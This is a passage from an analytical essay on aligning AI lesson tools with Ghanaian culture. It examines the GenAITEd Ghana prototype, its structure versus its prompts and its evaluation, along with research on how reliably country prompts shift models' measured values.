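This exceeds 6 once f is above about 0.31, or 25 of the 80 teachers. Without a script, more than half of the teachers would have needed to be skilled at prompting. The script therefore requires something much easier, a few minutes of attention.

Teachers' attention may also be scarce, though. Varuvel Dennison (2025) describes low-resource schools where teachers face overcrowded classes, staff shortages and heavy administrative work, and often teach several subjects and grades. A teacher with four subjects in each of three grades would go through the questions twelve times to plan one lesson for each class. The tool could save her town and languages after the first time, but the questions about local practices, which take more thought, change with the topic.

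### Errors that users do not notice

A script helps a teacher pass on what she knows, but it is less useful when she lacks that knowledge herself. ASCD recommends that teachers from outside their students' communities use AI to generate texts and case studies that reflect the local context. Such a teacher relies on the model for the knowledge she would need to check its work.

The assistant for Ghanaian student teachers made both obvious errors and errors that are hard to notice. For a school in Gambaga, in the North East Region, it noted that many children speak Mampruli and suggested a game in which pupils blend separate sounds into familiar words. In one item, the teacher says "t", "a", "m" and "a", and the class is supposed to answer "Tamale", although the last syllable is missing. Any careful teacher could catch that mistake, but a newcomer from Accra would find it much harder to spot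 a wrong Mampruli word. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* reports that the assistant sometimes invented content in underrepresented local languages. One of the specialists who evaluated the lesson planner, all of whom were familiar with local languages, wrote that "most of the translations are not accurate".

Both tools used semi-automated prompting, which Nyaaba and colleagues credit with reducing ambiguity and hallucination (false content). The claim about ambiguity is plausible, since a summary exposes misunderstandings. But the teacher confirms the summary before the system writes the lesson, so this check cannot catch bad translations in the lesson.

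Omissions are even harder to notice. The official NaCCA plans covered national priorities such as gender equity and sustainability more systematically than the planner's lessons did. Nyaaba and colleagues explain that the generated lessons depended heavily on "the specificity of prompts and the vigilance of the teacher". If a teacher does not think to mention gender equity, the lesson may leave it out with no sign that it is missing.

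Sometimes better prompts would solve the problem. When the researchers in the 2024 pilot gave the assessment tool only the names of countries, it treated each country as a single culture. It gave Ghana, for example, traditional stories of lions and antelopes. The researchers then advised teachers to describe their students' backgrounds in more detail. A script could require a district and a language, so that teachers would not have to know about this weakness. However, whoever wrote the script would have to know about it, and that knowledge would then be part of the system. The practical case for supplying values in conversation is strongest where the teacher knows her class and somebody else has studied the model's faults.

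### Culture as something people do

The theoretical argument draws heavily on a study of photocopiers. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman described pairs of people trying to use a copier with a computerised help system at Xerox's research centre in California. The system was designed on the assumption that users were following a plan, which it tried to infer from their actions, and it often gave instructions that no longer fitted what they were doing. Suchman concluded that people do not carry out plans the way a computer runs a program. A canoeist might plan a route down rapids, but in the water she responds to the current. The plan still helps her start from a good position. On this view, a stored value such as "respect elders" is also useful as a starting point.

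Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, applies similar thinking to the evaluation of AI. He objects to tests built on fixed definitions of culture, such as that of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who called it "the collective programming of the mind" and compared societies on six dimensions, including their acceptance of hierarchy. Mwesigwa thinks researchers should start by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" and study the circumstances in which a value or practice means something to the people involved.

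Using the pounding of fufu as an example may connect a science lesson to home for a class in the Ashanti Region. For pupils in the north who mostly eat *tuo zaafi*, a stiff porridge, it may be just another example from somewhere else. A reviewer who counts cultural elements would give the lesson the same credit in both classes.

Mwesigwa's title refers to the softmax function, which a language model uses to turn raw scores for possible next words into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of word i is

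e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Suppose a model is choosing an example for a lesson and scores snow at 3, a river at 2 and millet at 1. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Snow has three times millet's score but more than seven times its probability. Mwesigwa uses the function as a metaphor for how AI favours common expressions over rare ones and treats what is statistically likely as culturally appropriate.

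Prompting can help because a model scores each possible next word based on the text before it. Mentioning Bolgatanga, in northern Ghana, may raise the score for "millet" and lower the score for "snow". But a prompt can only draw on what the model has learned. If the training data contained almost no Mampruli, naming Gambaga, a town where the language is spoken, will not supply the missing vocabulary.

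Mwesigwa accepts that cultures have some things in common, following the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who argued that people from different cultures could not communicate without some universals. These include the abilities to form general concepts and learn from examples, and a concern for others that Wiredu called sympathetic impartiality. This helps the case for conversation, since a teacher can explain a local practice to an outsider only if the two of them already share some concepts.

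Still, a theory of how people make culture does not show that a model can follow them as they do it. Suchman's copier registered only actions that changed its state, such as a button press, and had no access to what its users said to each other. A chatbot receives much more, but its information about a classroom is usually limited to what the teacher has typed, so it can miss that half the class looks puzzled by the okra.

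The theory also creates a difficulty for semi-automated prompting. If a ministry cannot write down a culture, neither can a teacher in four short answers. The theory favours a long exchange in which she keeps correcting the system as the lesson develops, but busy teachers have least time for that kind of conversation. Mwesigwa does not recommend prompting over training. He tests no models in his position paper, and he praises grassroots groups such as Masakhane for adapting language technology to local settings.

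### Bidirectional alignment and the GPT-4o case study

Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, go further towards the interactive position and offer some data. They criticise the usual approach as one-directional, because developers take values from a standard survey and embed them in a model. They call for a "bidirectional" process in which developers first ask people which of their values matter for a particular AI system, then align the system through forms of interaction that users help to shape.

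One argument for supplying values in conversation is that people want different things from different AI systems. Studies have found, for instance, unexpected trust in medical AI among some marginalised communities and sharp differences between countries in attitudes to military AI. A general survey about family and religion would not reveal either. A teacher might also want an AI tutor to be deferential with pupils but blunt when it checks her lesson plans.

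The other reason is that the form of an interaction affects the values a model expresses. To test this, the researchers took 72 survey questions with two possible answers and told GPT-4o to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. They asked each question in three styles, which required the model to give only the number of an answer, explain its reasoning before choosing, or respond in an open-ended scenario such as writing an editorial or speaking on a radio show. They collected 100 responses for each question, country and style, and used GPT-4 to identify the position taken in the longer ones. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and found that GPT-4 had been right 98% of the time.

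They then compared the model's answers with those of real respondents, using a similarity score based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move to match the other. With two options, the distance is |p − q|, where p and q are the shares of people and of model responses choosing the first option. The similarity is normally 1 minus the distance, so if 60% of Indians say yes and the model says yes 95% of the time, the score is 0.65.

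| Country | Number only | Reasoning first | Open-ended scenario | Scenario responses with no clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Reasoning first gave the best score for every country, 0.05 to 0.08 better than answering with a number. Bravansky and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment depends on how people structure their interactions with a system. But the differences are small, and the confidence intervals for the three styles overlap within each country. The scenario scores also leave out the many responses that took no clear position, such as balanced editorials.

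None of the scores is high, either. If similarity is 1 minus the distance, a coin toss would score 0.8 in a country that split 70 to 30 on every question. It would score below 0.71 only if the majority averaged more than 79%.

The experiment contained no conversation, which is a larger problem for the dispute over where values should come from. Every request was a single message, nobody corrected the model, and the cultural instruction was the same in all three styles. The styles differed in the form of the task, which a developer can control as easily as a user can. An instruction to reason before answering could go in a system prompt and reach every teacher. The human benchmark was also a collection of survey answers, the kind of static source the researchers want to move beyond. They acknowledge that they tested one model on one task. The study is a good reason to test a tool in the form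 teachers will use, but it does not show that users supply values better than developers do.

### Judging replies by thick description

If survey scores miss what matters, evaluators need another standard. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) borrows the idea of thick description from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. Geertz pointed out that a twitch and a wink can be the same movement of the eyelid. A thin description records the movement, while a thick description explains what it means to the people present, for example that one boy is signalling to another behind the teacher's back.

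By analogy, a "thick output" is a reply that reflects the meaning of a situation as well as the facts. Suppose a teacher tells a chatbot that a pupil goes silent whenever she asks him a question. He might be showing respect, have trouble understanding English, or be afraid of being laughed at. The chatbot could give a thin reply listing five ways to increase participation, or a thicker one asking whether he is also silent with his friends and whether children in his community usually answer adults at length.

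Orlowski and colleagues set three necessary conditions for cultural alignment. The model must contain an adequate representation of the cultural context in which people will use it. It must be capable of thick outputs. Each reply must be anchored in the context and intentions that the user's prompt expresses or implies. They infer that alignment makes sense only for individual interactions, not as a general property of a model, because it is users who find cultural meaning in a reply.

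The anchoring condition supports the interactive camp, because a model cannot respond to a pupil's silence until somebody mentions it, however well it was trained. The representation condition supports the other camp, because a prompt cannot make up for everything the model never learned, and Orlowski and colleagues call for high-quality data from specific contexts. If all three conditions are necessary, neither prompting nor training is enough alone.

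Their conclusion about individual interactions also needs qualifying. A ministry choosing a tool for thousands of teachers has to know how it will usually behave, and evaluators could still learn this by judging replies one at a time. They could collect exchanges from teachers in many districts, ask each teacher whether the reply fitted her situation, and report how often it did and how bad the failures were. Orlowski and colleagues recommend similar methods, including feedback from culturally diverse users and ethnographic study of AI in real settings, but do not test them on a model. Such work is slow. An ethnographer might spend a term on a few dozen lessons, and the supplier could replace the model before she finished.

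## GenAITEd Ghana: which parts are structure and which are prompts

GenAITEd Ghana is a web application for Ghana's colleges of education, which train the country's schoolteachers. Lecturers use it to set up AI agents for their courses, and student teachers talk to the agents by text or voice. Nyaaba and colleagues based their structural claim on this prototype, whose design shows what they meant by "structurally".

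GenAITEd Ghana was meant to make Ghana less dependent on foreign platforms. The assistant Nyaaba had designed for student teachers in 2025 was a customised version of ChatGPT, and Ghana's apps for senior high schools run on PlayLab AI, but GenAITEd Ghana has its own software. Six of the eight people who wrote the paper work at Ghanaian colleges or universities. According to *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI*, which Nyaaba also led, Ghana's national AI strategy for 2025–2035 leaves both the training of new teachers and culturally responsive AI underdeveloped.

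### One question, step by step

Suppose a student teacher at a college in Tamale is preparing a science lesson for Basic 1, the first year of primary school. She logs in, and her college, year, semester and specialism determine which courses she sees. She then types, "How do I introduce mixtures?"

The agent starts with semi-automated prompting, and she confirms that she wants a first lesson on mixtures for Basic 1.

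The program then parses the question, which means working out what kind of help she wants and how she has phrased it. Next it searches a database of the NaCCA curriculum by keyword and by meaning, so a question about "stirring things together" could still find the entry on mixtures. Nyaaba and colleagues had converted the official syllabuses for early grade, upper primary and junior high school into records with six fields. Filled in from NaCCA's *Science Curriculum for Primary Schools* (2019), the record for this question would look roughly like this:

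| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| subject | Science |
| grade_level | Basic 1 |
| strand | Diversity of Matter |
| sub_strand | Materials |
| core_competency | Communication and Collaboration; Personal Development and Leadership |
| learning_indicator | B1.1.2.3.1: a mixture is two or more materials put together (wording shortened) |

The code in the last row works like an address. Its parts give the class, strand, sub-strand, content standard and indicator, in that order.

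The official entry also suggests that pupils combine gari, a dried and grated cassava, with sand, or Milo, a malted chocolate drink, with milk powder, and describe what happens. NaCCA calls such suggestions exemplars, and they are the most local part of the entry. None of the six fields is for exemplars, although Nyaaba and colleagues write that the curriculum software also retrieves "exemplar activities". If the record omits them, a local example has to come from somewhere else.

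Some of it comes from the next step, in which the program combines the record with Ghanaian names, situations, proverbs and classroom terms in a prompt template. Nyaaba and colleagues list these elements but don't print a template, so the one below is an invented example. The program would fill the slots in braces for each question.

> You assist student teachers in Ghana's colleges of education. Use a warm, respectful tone. Keep to this curriculum record: {subject}, {grade_level}, {strand}, {sub_strand}, {core_competency}, {learning_indicator}. The user's college is in {region}. Suggest materials that schools there can find, and use Ghanaian names such as Ama or Yakubu. If a proverb fits the topic, include one and explain it. If the record does not cover the question, refer the user to the course lecturer. The user has confirmed this request: {summary}.

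For the student in Tamale, the program would insert the mixtures record, the Northern Region and her confirmed request, then send the whole text to a language model run by an outside company. The program mainly uses OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo but can switch to Anthropic's Claude or to models on Groq or Hugging Face. The answer comes back as text, structured data or speech. Voice replies took about 1.8 seconds on average.

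Finally, the program logs the conversation, including the curriculum reference and the model that answered.

### Sorting the components

The components fall into three groups. Program and data are the ordinary software and its stored records. Standing prompts are prewritten instructions that the program sends to the model whatever the user types. Live prompts are created during the conversation.

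| Group | Component | What it does | Who supplies the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and data | Curriculum database | Stores the records that the program searches | NaCCA, through administrators who upload it |
| Program and data | Login and roles | Gives teachers, student teachers and administrators different permissions | Developers and administrators |
| Program and data | Passkeys | Admit up to five people to a shared session | The program, when a teacher creates a group |
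| Program and data | Logs | Record conversations, curriculum references, models and response times | The program |
| Program and data | Model routing | Chooses which company's model answers | Developers |
| Program and data | Speech software | Turns speech into text and text into speech | Developers and outside suppliers |
| Standing prompts | Master prompt | Sets the tone, the ethical limits and the respective roles of teacher and AI | Developers |
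| Standing prompts | Context modifiers | Add the grade, the subject and local material such as Twi proverbs | Developers |
| Standing prompts | Format, voice and web-search instructions | Shape the answer and limit the use of outside sources | Developers |
| Standing prompts | Settings of a course agent | Fix its subject, grade, tone and ethical limits | The lecturer who creates it |
| Live prompts | Clarifying questions and summaries | Draw out and confirm what the user wants | Developers write the pattern, users fill it |
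| Live prompts | The user's messages | Ask, add context and correct | The user |

A student without the passkey cannot join a session, no matter how persuasively she writes. But little of the software in the first group is cultural. A college in Norway, for example, could use the same logins and passkeys.

The curriculum database is the main exception, since its content is Ghanaian and students cannot change it. But once the program fetches a record, that record is only a few more lines of text in the prompt.

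The standing prompts supply most of what people would recognise as culture: the names, proverbs, classroom analogies and respectful tone. Nyaaba and colleagues write that culture and curriculum are "embedded into system architecture rather than retrofitted through prompts", but the architecture they describe includes a folder of prompt files, and they say in their abstract that "system-level prompts" enforce the curriculum boundaries and ethical constraints. Elsewhere in the paper, they openly call the design a "two-layer prompt engineering framework". Much of the structure is therefore prompt text written before the conversation began.

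The paper describes "guardrail firewalls" that keep agents within their roles and the curriculum, but doesn't explain whether they are code or more prompt text.

Whether local material is stored or generated also matters. The context modifiers might contain a list of Twi proverbs, checked by a fluent speaker, from which the program picks one. The proverbs are then data, and one check covers every user. Or the file might only instruct the model to include a proverb, as the invented template does. The model would then generate a proverb for each student that nobody had checked. The paper's description fits either design.

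Twi might also be the wrong language for the class in Tamale, where most pupils speak Dagbani. The prototype's early-grade assistant works in English and Twi, although the speech software also covers Dagbani and Ewe. The student teacher would have to mention Dagbani in her prompt, so she may still have to correct the defaults of a system built in Ghana.

### Whose model it is

Nyaaba and colleagues compare GenAITEd Ghana with four national projects whose developers trained or fine-tuned language models: Japan's Fugaku-LLM, South Korea's HyperCLOVA X Think, India's Airavata and Russia's GigaChat.

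The Ghanaian team reports no cultural training of its main language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model kept whatever values it had from OpenAI's training, and GenAITEd Ghana changed only the text the model received. The paper also describes speech models that developers had fine-tuned for English, Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Such training can help software recognise a Dagbani word or pronounce it properly, but it doesn't affect whether the language model suggests gari or breakfast cereal for the lesson on mixtures.

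The paper is inconsistent about where the system runs. One table lists "optional local hosting" as a feature, and another describes the system as "locally hosted". A college could keep the application and the curriculum database on its own server, but every request to GPT-4 Turbo would still go to OpenAI. Running an openly available model on the same server would avoid this, and the link to Hugging Face allows for one, but the team does not report trying it. If the internet fails, the application can show pages it has already saved but cannot get new answers from a remote model.

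Because of this dependence, a college that installed the prototype today would have to run it on a model its designers had not tested. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of the models it is withdrawing, set the shutdown of GPT-4 Turbo for 23 October 2026, less than ten months after the paper came out, and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute. OpenAI advises developers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the outputs before they switch. For GenAITEd Ghana, those requests would have to include questions about proverbs and local materials as well as checks that the software still runs.

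### Prompts written in advance and prompts written in use

Who wrote an instruction and whether it persists may matter more than whether it is a prompt. This gives the designers a good defence against the criticism that their structure is only prompts.

The invented template includes a line about suggesting materials that local schools can find. That line would affect only one conversation if a student teacher typed it, but in the template it reaches every student and lecturers can inspect it beforehand. The model may receive exactly the same sentence in both cases. Similarly, a school's written rules carry more weight than a remark in the staff room, even though both are only words and staff can break the rules.

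On this view, standing prompts are a weak form of structural encoding, so the cultural part of GenAITEd Ghana is mostly both structure and prompts.

Events at OpenAI strengthen the defence in one respect. In June 2026 the company announced that it would close a feature for storing reusable prompts on its platform, and it told developers to move the text into their own code by 30 November. GenAITEd Ghana's prompts were already in its own files, so its developers can keep them through any change of model, including a move to another company's. A fine-tuned OpenAI model would have been less secure, because OpenAI withdraws fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as the models they are based on. Since 7 May 2026 it has also refused new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform from organisations that had never used the service. Prompts kept in a developer's own files can therefore outlast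 fine-tuning, at least when another company owns the model, although a new model may follow them differently.

This defence partly supports the case for prompts, because if a well-written block of text is enough to convey the cultural values, Ghana could publish it for teachers to paste into any chatbot. GenAITEd Ghana would still fetch the right curriculum record automatically, reach students who would never paste in a prompt, and let lecturers see what students ask. These are good reasons to build the system, but they concern delivery and supervision more than the values themselves.

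Live prompts are still needed to supply facts the designers cannot know, such as that the student's practice school has no running water this week. The standing prompts then shape how the model uses this information.

Course agents are hard to classify as either structure or prompts. A lecturer creates one by choosing a subject and grade, setting its tone and ethical limits, and giving it a voice. Choosing these settings is a form of prompting, and they act as a standing prompt whenever students use the agent. The paper's example, "Mr. Nabang", is modelled on an art education teacher and speaks in a warm, reflective way meant to recall how elders guide young people. One of the paper's eight authors is named Macharious Nabang. Nyaaba and colleagues do not report what happens if a lecturer's settings conflict with the master prompt.

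### What the feature tests found

The designers began their evaluation by simulating use. They logged in as teachers and student teachers, activated courses by college, year and semester, created agents and groups, and held text and voice conversations. They then checked the logs, transcripts and screenshots to see whether each feature had worked as intended.

| Feature | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
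| NaCCA curriculum activation | Tested | Fully functional |
| Customising an AI agent | Tested | Fully functional |
| Group sessions with passkeys | Tested | Fully functional |
| Text conversation | Tested | Fully functional |
| Voice conversation with an AI avatar | Tested | Fully functional |
| Cloning a teacher's voice | Partially tested | Unreliable; needs another model |
| Long-term conversation history | Partially tested | Stores single sessions only |
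| Video generation | Prototype | Needs more advanced models |
| Avatar images of teachers | Planned | Not tested |

"Fully functional" here means that the software ran without system-level errors. For example, a lecturer could create an agent, and students could talk to it. The tests did not cover whether the agent taught art well.

Nyaaba and colleagues report that the system "consistently mapped" questions to the right subjects, grades and indicators, but they do not give the number of questions or mismatches. These figures would be useful because the official documents are inconsistent. NaCCA's science curriculum lists Cycles as strand 3 in its overview table but as strand 2 in its indicator codes. Software that combined the table and the codes without correcting this could file a lesson on evaporation under the wrong strand. None of the six fields records a college course or semester,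 so it is also unclear which record would match a student's question about her own degree course rather than the school curriculum.

Lecturers can join student groups, read transcripts and correct misconceptions, and the designers count this oversight among the system's main safeguards. But the system could not fully retrieve conversations across several days, which makes auditing harder. A reviewer would need those older conversations to check whether an agent's examples had become less local over a term. The team also logged word error rates for speech recognition, but published none for Twi, Dagbani or Ewe.

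The simulation did not compare the system with a well-prompted general chatbot, which is its most important gap for the dispute over structure and prompts. Evaluators could put the same questions to the same model in four ways: with no context, with a student teacher's own prompt, with the designers' standing prompts pasted in by hand, and through the full system. Judges who knew the districts could then rate the answers without knowing which setup produced them. If the pasted prompts did as well as the full system, the cultural fit would come mostly from the wording. If the full system did clearly better, retrieval would be a likely reason.

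*Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* cites a simpler comparison of this kind, a 2024 study in which Kwon built a customised chatbot for trainee mathematics teachers. The chatbot's answers scored 3.73 out of 5 on average, against 2.86 for ordinary ChatGPT and 4.52 for a human expert. Customisation evidently helped, though a well-prompted ChatGPT might have closed some of the gap.

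### The policy check and the five experts

For the second part of the evaluation, Nyaaba and colleagues compared the prototype's features with policy documents from UNESCO, the OECD and the African Union. They grouped the requirements under five headings and listed the features that answered each one:

- For transparency, they counted interaction logs and the curriculum references attached to answers.
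- For fairness and inclusion, they counted speech in four languages, culturally grounded prompts and offline caching.
- Privacy and security rested on logins, role-based permissions, encrypted voice data and the option of local hosting.
- Accountability rested on control by the institution, audit logs and local oversight.
- For human-centred teaching, they pointed to teacher dashboards, feedback views and tools for running groups.

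The prototype has at least one feature under every heading, which is useful for a college that must show it has thought about these duties. However, the designers matched the features to the headings themselves, and a feature could count without evidence that it worked. "Culturally grounded prompts" count towards fairness whether or not the replies are fair. A stricter check would, for instance, compare the accuracy of answers given to students who speak Dagbani and students who speak Twi.

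The third part relied on five Ghanaian teacher educators, who answered a structured questionnaire. They included senior lecturers, a head of department and a professor who had been a dean of teacher education. Their fields were mathematics, early grade, art and science education. It is unclear whether they used the system, because Nyaaba and colleagues write in their description of the procedure that the experts "interacted with the system", but in their description of the analysis that the experts reviewed "a recorded demonstration".

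The difference matters because someone using a chatbot can ask about her own district and notice a wrong word, while a recording shows questions that another person chose. For example, the team's public demonstration video shows art education teachers talking to the Mr. Nabang assistant, which would tell a mathematics lecturer little about how the system explains fractions.

The five were enthusiastic. One called the prototype "a bold and exciting step forward", and another described it as "a culturally relevant national asset". All of them thought it fitted the NaCCA curriculum and its emphasis on competencies. They expected it to help student teachers plan lessons, reflect on their progress and practise teaching in simulations where mistakes would do no harm. One thought that to succeed it would also need a practical plan for poor infrastructure and unequal access.

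Nyaaba and colleagues sorted the comments into five themes and found that all five experts supported every theme. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what teacher educators in general think. Even if the experts had been a random sample, their unanimity would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with only 55% of teacher educators sharing their view. The questionnaire also directed the experts to topics such as cultural relevance and teacher agency, which then reappeared among the themes.

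Their opinions are the paper's only direct evidence of cultural fit. Nobody checked a sample of answers for mistranslated words, misused proverbs or examples from the wrong region. Such a check would have been worthwhile because the 2025 assistant sometimes invented content in local languages. A lecturer can sincerely say that a system feels Ghanaian without having seen an answer that gets a Dagbani word wrong.

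The experts also had doubts, mainly about the agents that lecturers would create. Besides the warning about "a poorly configured AI", one said that an agent's usefulness would depend on "the quality of the teacher's input" and that lecturers would have to review its output. Another expected uneven quality and possible bias, and wanted strong oversight. Nyaaba and colleagues recommend training lecturers, which would help. A college could also require a second lecturer to test each agent before students use it.

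The experts also worried about over-reliance. One feared "the risk of loss of human judgment", since a teacher has to understand pupils' emotions and social circumstances as well as the lesson content. Another thought student teachers might depend on the agents so much that they would have less real contact with people and develop less judgment of their own. A culturally accurate agent could make this worse. If it always supplies a suitable local example, the student in Tamale may never learn to find one herself, and she will need that skill when she teaches in a village with no internet connection.

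The designers could not test this fear because they evaluated the technology and did not measure learning. A later study could have student teachers plan lessons with the agent for a term, then plan one without it, and compare that last plan with those of classmates who had never used the agent.

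## How reliably prompts change a model's cultural values

GenAITEd Ghana's standing prompts tell an OpenAI model that it is helping student teachers in Ghana. Researchers have mostly used surveys to measure how far such prompts change a model's values. In a technique called cultural prompting, they tell the model to answer as a person from a named country would, then check whether its answers move closer to that country's.

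### Cultural prompting on the values map

The best-known test is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The version they published in 2024 covers 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They asked each model the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, first telling it to answer as "an average human being", with no nationality, and then as someone born and living in a particular country, such as Thailand. They averaged the results over ten wordings of the description, including "typical person" and "world citizen", except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew after they had tested only one wording.

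They then rescaled the map's two weighted sums of answers, PC1 and PC2, into coordinates:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Higher values of x mean more self-expression, and higher values of y mean more secular. Suppose a model's sums are 1.6 and 0.3, which puts it at about (3.3, 0.5), and an imaginary country sits at (−0.3, −1.0). The cultural distance between them is

d = √((3.3 + 0.3)² + (0.5 + 1.0)²) = √15.21 = 3.9.

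With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o's cultural distance from Ghana was 3.95. Only Jordan and Libya were further away, and Finland was the closest, at 0.20.

Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance by about a third, from 2.42 to 1.57. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the prompt helped for only 71% of countries, and for the other 31 it made no difference or increased the distance. GPT-4o closely matched Finland without the prompt, but naming the country raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though GPT-4o had not matched it closely before.

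Cultural prompting therefore worked well on average, but its results varied from country to country. A developer in Accra would need to look up Ghana's own result, because the average doesn't rule out a result like Jordan's or Taiwan's. The map's two dimensions also capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers.

### Stability, extrapolation and steering

Results like these might reflect the questionnaire more than the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind such results, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models.

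They called the first assumption stability. If a model has cultural values, they should stay the same under changes that don't affect a question's meaning. The researchers took 180 opinion questions with human answers from 15 countries, reversed the order of the answer options, and had the models reply with either an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes in format often moved the models' answers by more than that.

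The models were also unstable when they weren't asked about values directly. In a simulated hiring task, they rated pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Their preferences changed when they had to give reasons before rating the letters. On some dimensions, their preferences also changed when they played a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

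Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's survey for 65 countries, grouped the countries by their scores on his six dimensions, and then regrouped them using fewer. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The human data showed the same pattern, so this is a weakness of short cultural surveys in general. A developer who checks a tutor's attitude to authority therefore learns little about its attitude to risk.

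The most important assumption behind prompting is that prompts can steer a model. The researchers told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, first with a published prompt and then with one that software had tuned on half of the questions. With the published prompt, the average distance between the models and the people they were told to represent was 6.14 times the average distance between people from different countries. With the tuned prompt, it was 1.94 times. So even with the tuned prompt, people from another country were, on average, closer to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it.

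The format may explain part of this gap. On a four-point question, a model must choose 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If the human figures are national averages, one country might score 0.50 and another 0.55. The model's closest possible answer is then 0.17 away from the first country's score, while the second country's score is only 0.05 away. Still, tuning reduced the ratio by more than two-thirds, so the wording of the published prompt accounted for much of the original failure.

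These findings are compatible with the improvement on the map. A prompt can move a model much closer to Jordan than its default position and still leave it further from Jordan than Turkey is. The map also averages ten answers into two numbers, so errors on individual questions can cancel out.

A final experiment shows how easily a survey can create a preference. Earlier research had asked GPT-4o questions that forced it to favour one country or another, and found that it valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking with forced choices, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

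### How much of the Western lean comes from the survey

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the part of the map test that names no country, using twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion is justifiable, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. The other ten, including the four Chinese models, all landed on the self-expression side.

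Their exact positions were less dependable. When the researchers made the instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral, Mistral 7B moved by up to 2.41 units, nearly three times GPT-4o's average gain from being told a country. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

Nguyen and Ahmad summarised the problem in a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

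NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first term is the spread of answers when the same prompt is repeated, the second is the spread across rewordings, and the third is the spread between the models' average answers. When the ratio is above 1, the noise exceeds the differences between models. That happened in 49 of 117 cases (42%). GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Replacing "How important is God" with a question about "the role of God" had earlier raised that item's median ratio from 0.95 to 1.45.

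They conclude that the Western lean reflects how researchers have given models the survey, with ten questions in English, more than it reflects training data. Their results are evidence against the simple idea that a model takes on the values of the country that built it. However, the ratio is a poor measure of a lean that all the models share. If twelve models rated the justifiability of divorce at 9 or 10 and a country's people averaged 3, every model would be far from the country's average, but the ratio could be high because the models hardly differed from one another.

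A very different questionnaire also suggests that the lean is real. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours in ten situations. When no society was named, three of the models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. However, these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own answers in the survey.

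### Country prompts on 2026 models

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to mention a country in a prompt. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Jordan and English in Kenya. The table shows what share of the gap between a model's default answers and the human answers each prompt closed, calculated from their averages. A minus sign means the prompt widened the gap.

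| Model | Question in the local language, no country | "I am from Kenya" | "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. Gemini's result calls for some caution because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions.

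No model could have scored 100%, so even the best figures look worse than they are. Each model gave one answer per question, and the researchers compared it with the whole spread of human answers. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, "yes" is the best possible answer and still leaves a gap of 0.4. For the same reason, these percentages do not show that prompting has become worse since GPT-4o.

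The prompts also changed answers much more than they improved them. GPT-5.4's predictions differed from its default answers by 0.261 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but were only 0.073 closer to people's actual answers. The predictions improved most on questions about religion. Questions about trust in institutions and democracy were harder, and GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. The prompts worked relatively well for Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia, but improved predictions little for Britain, Canada and the United States.

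"I am from Ghana" is the most natural of these prompts for a teacher to write, but it has one of the weakest effects. Whether it should have a stronger one is debatable, since someone who mentions her nationality hasn't asked the chatbot to agree with her compatriots. A lesson tool could instead have the model predict how local parents would see a topic and use that prediction to plan the lesson.

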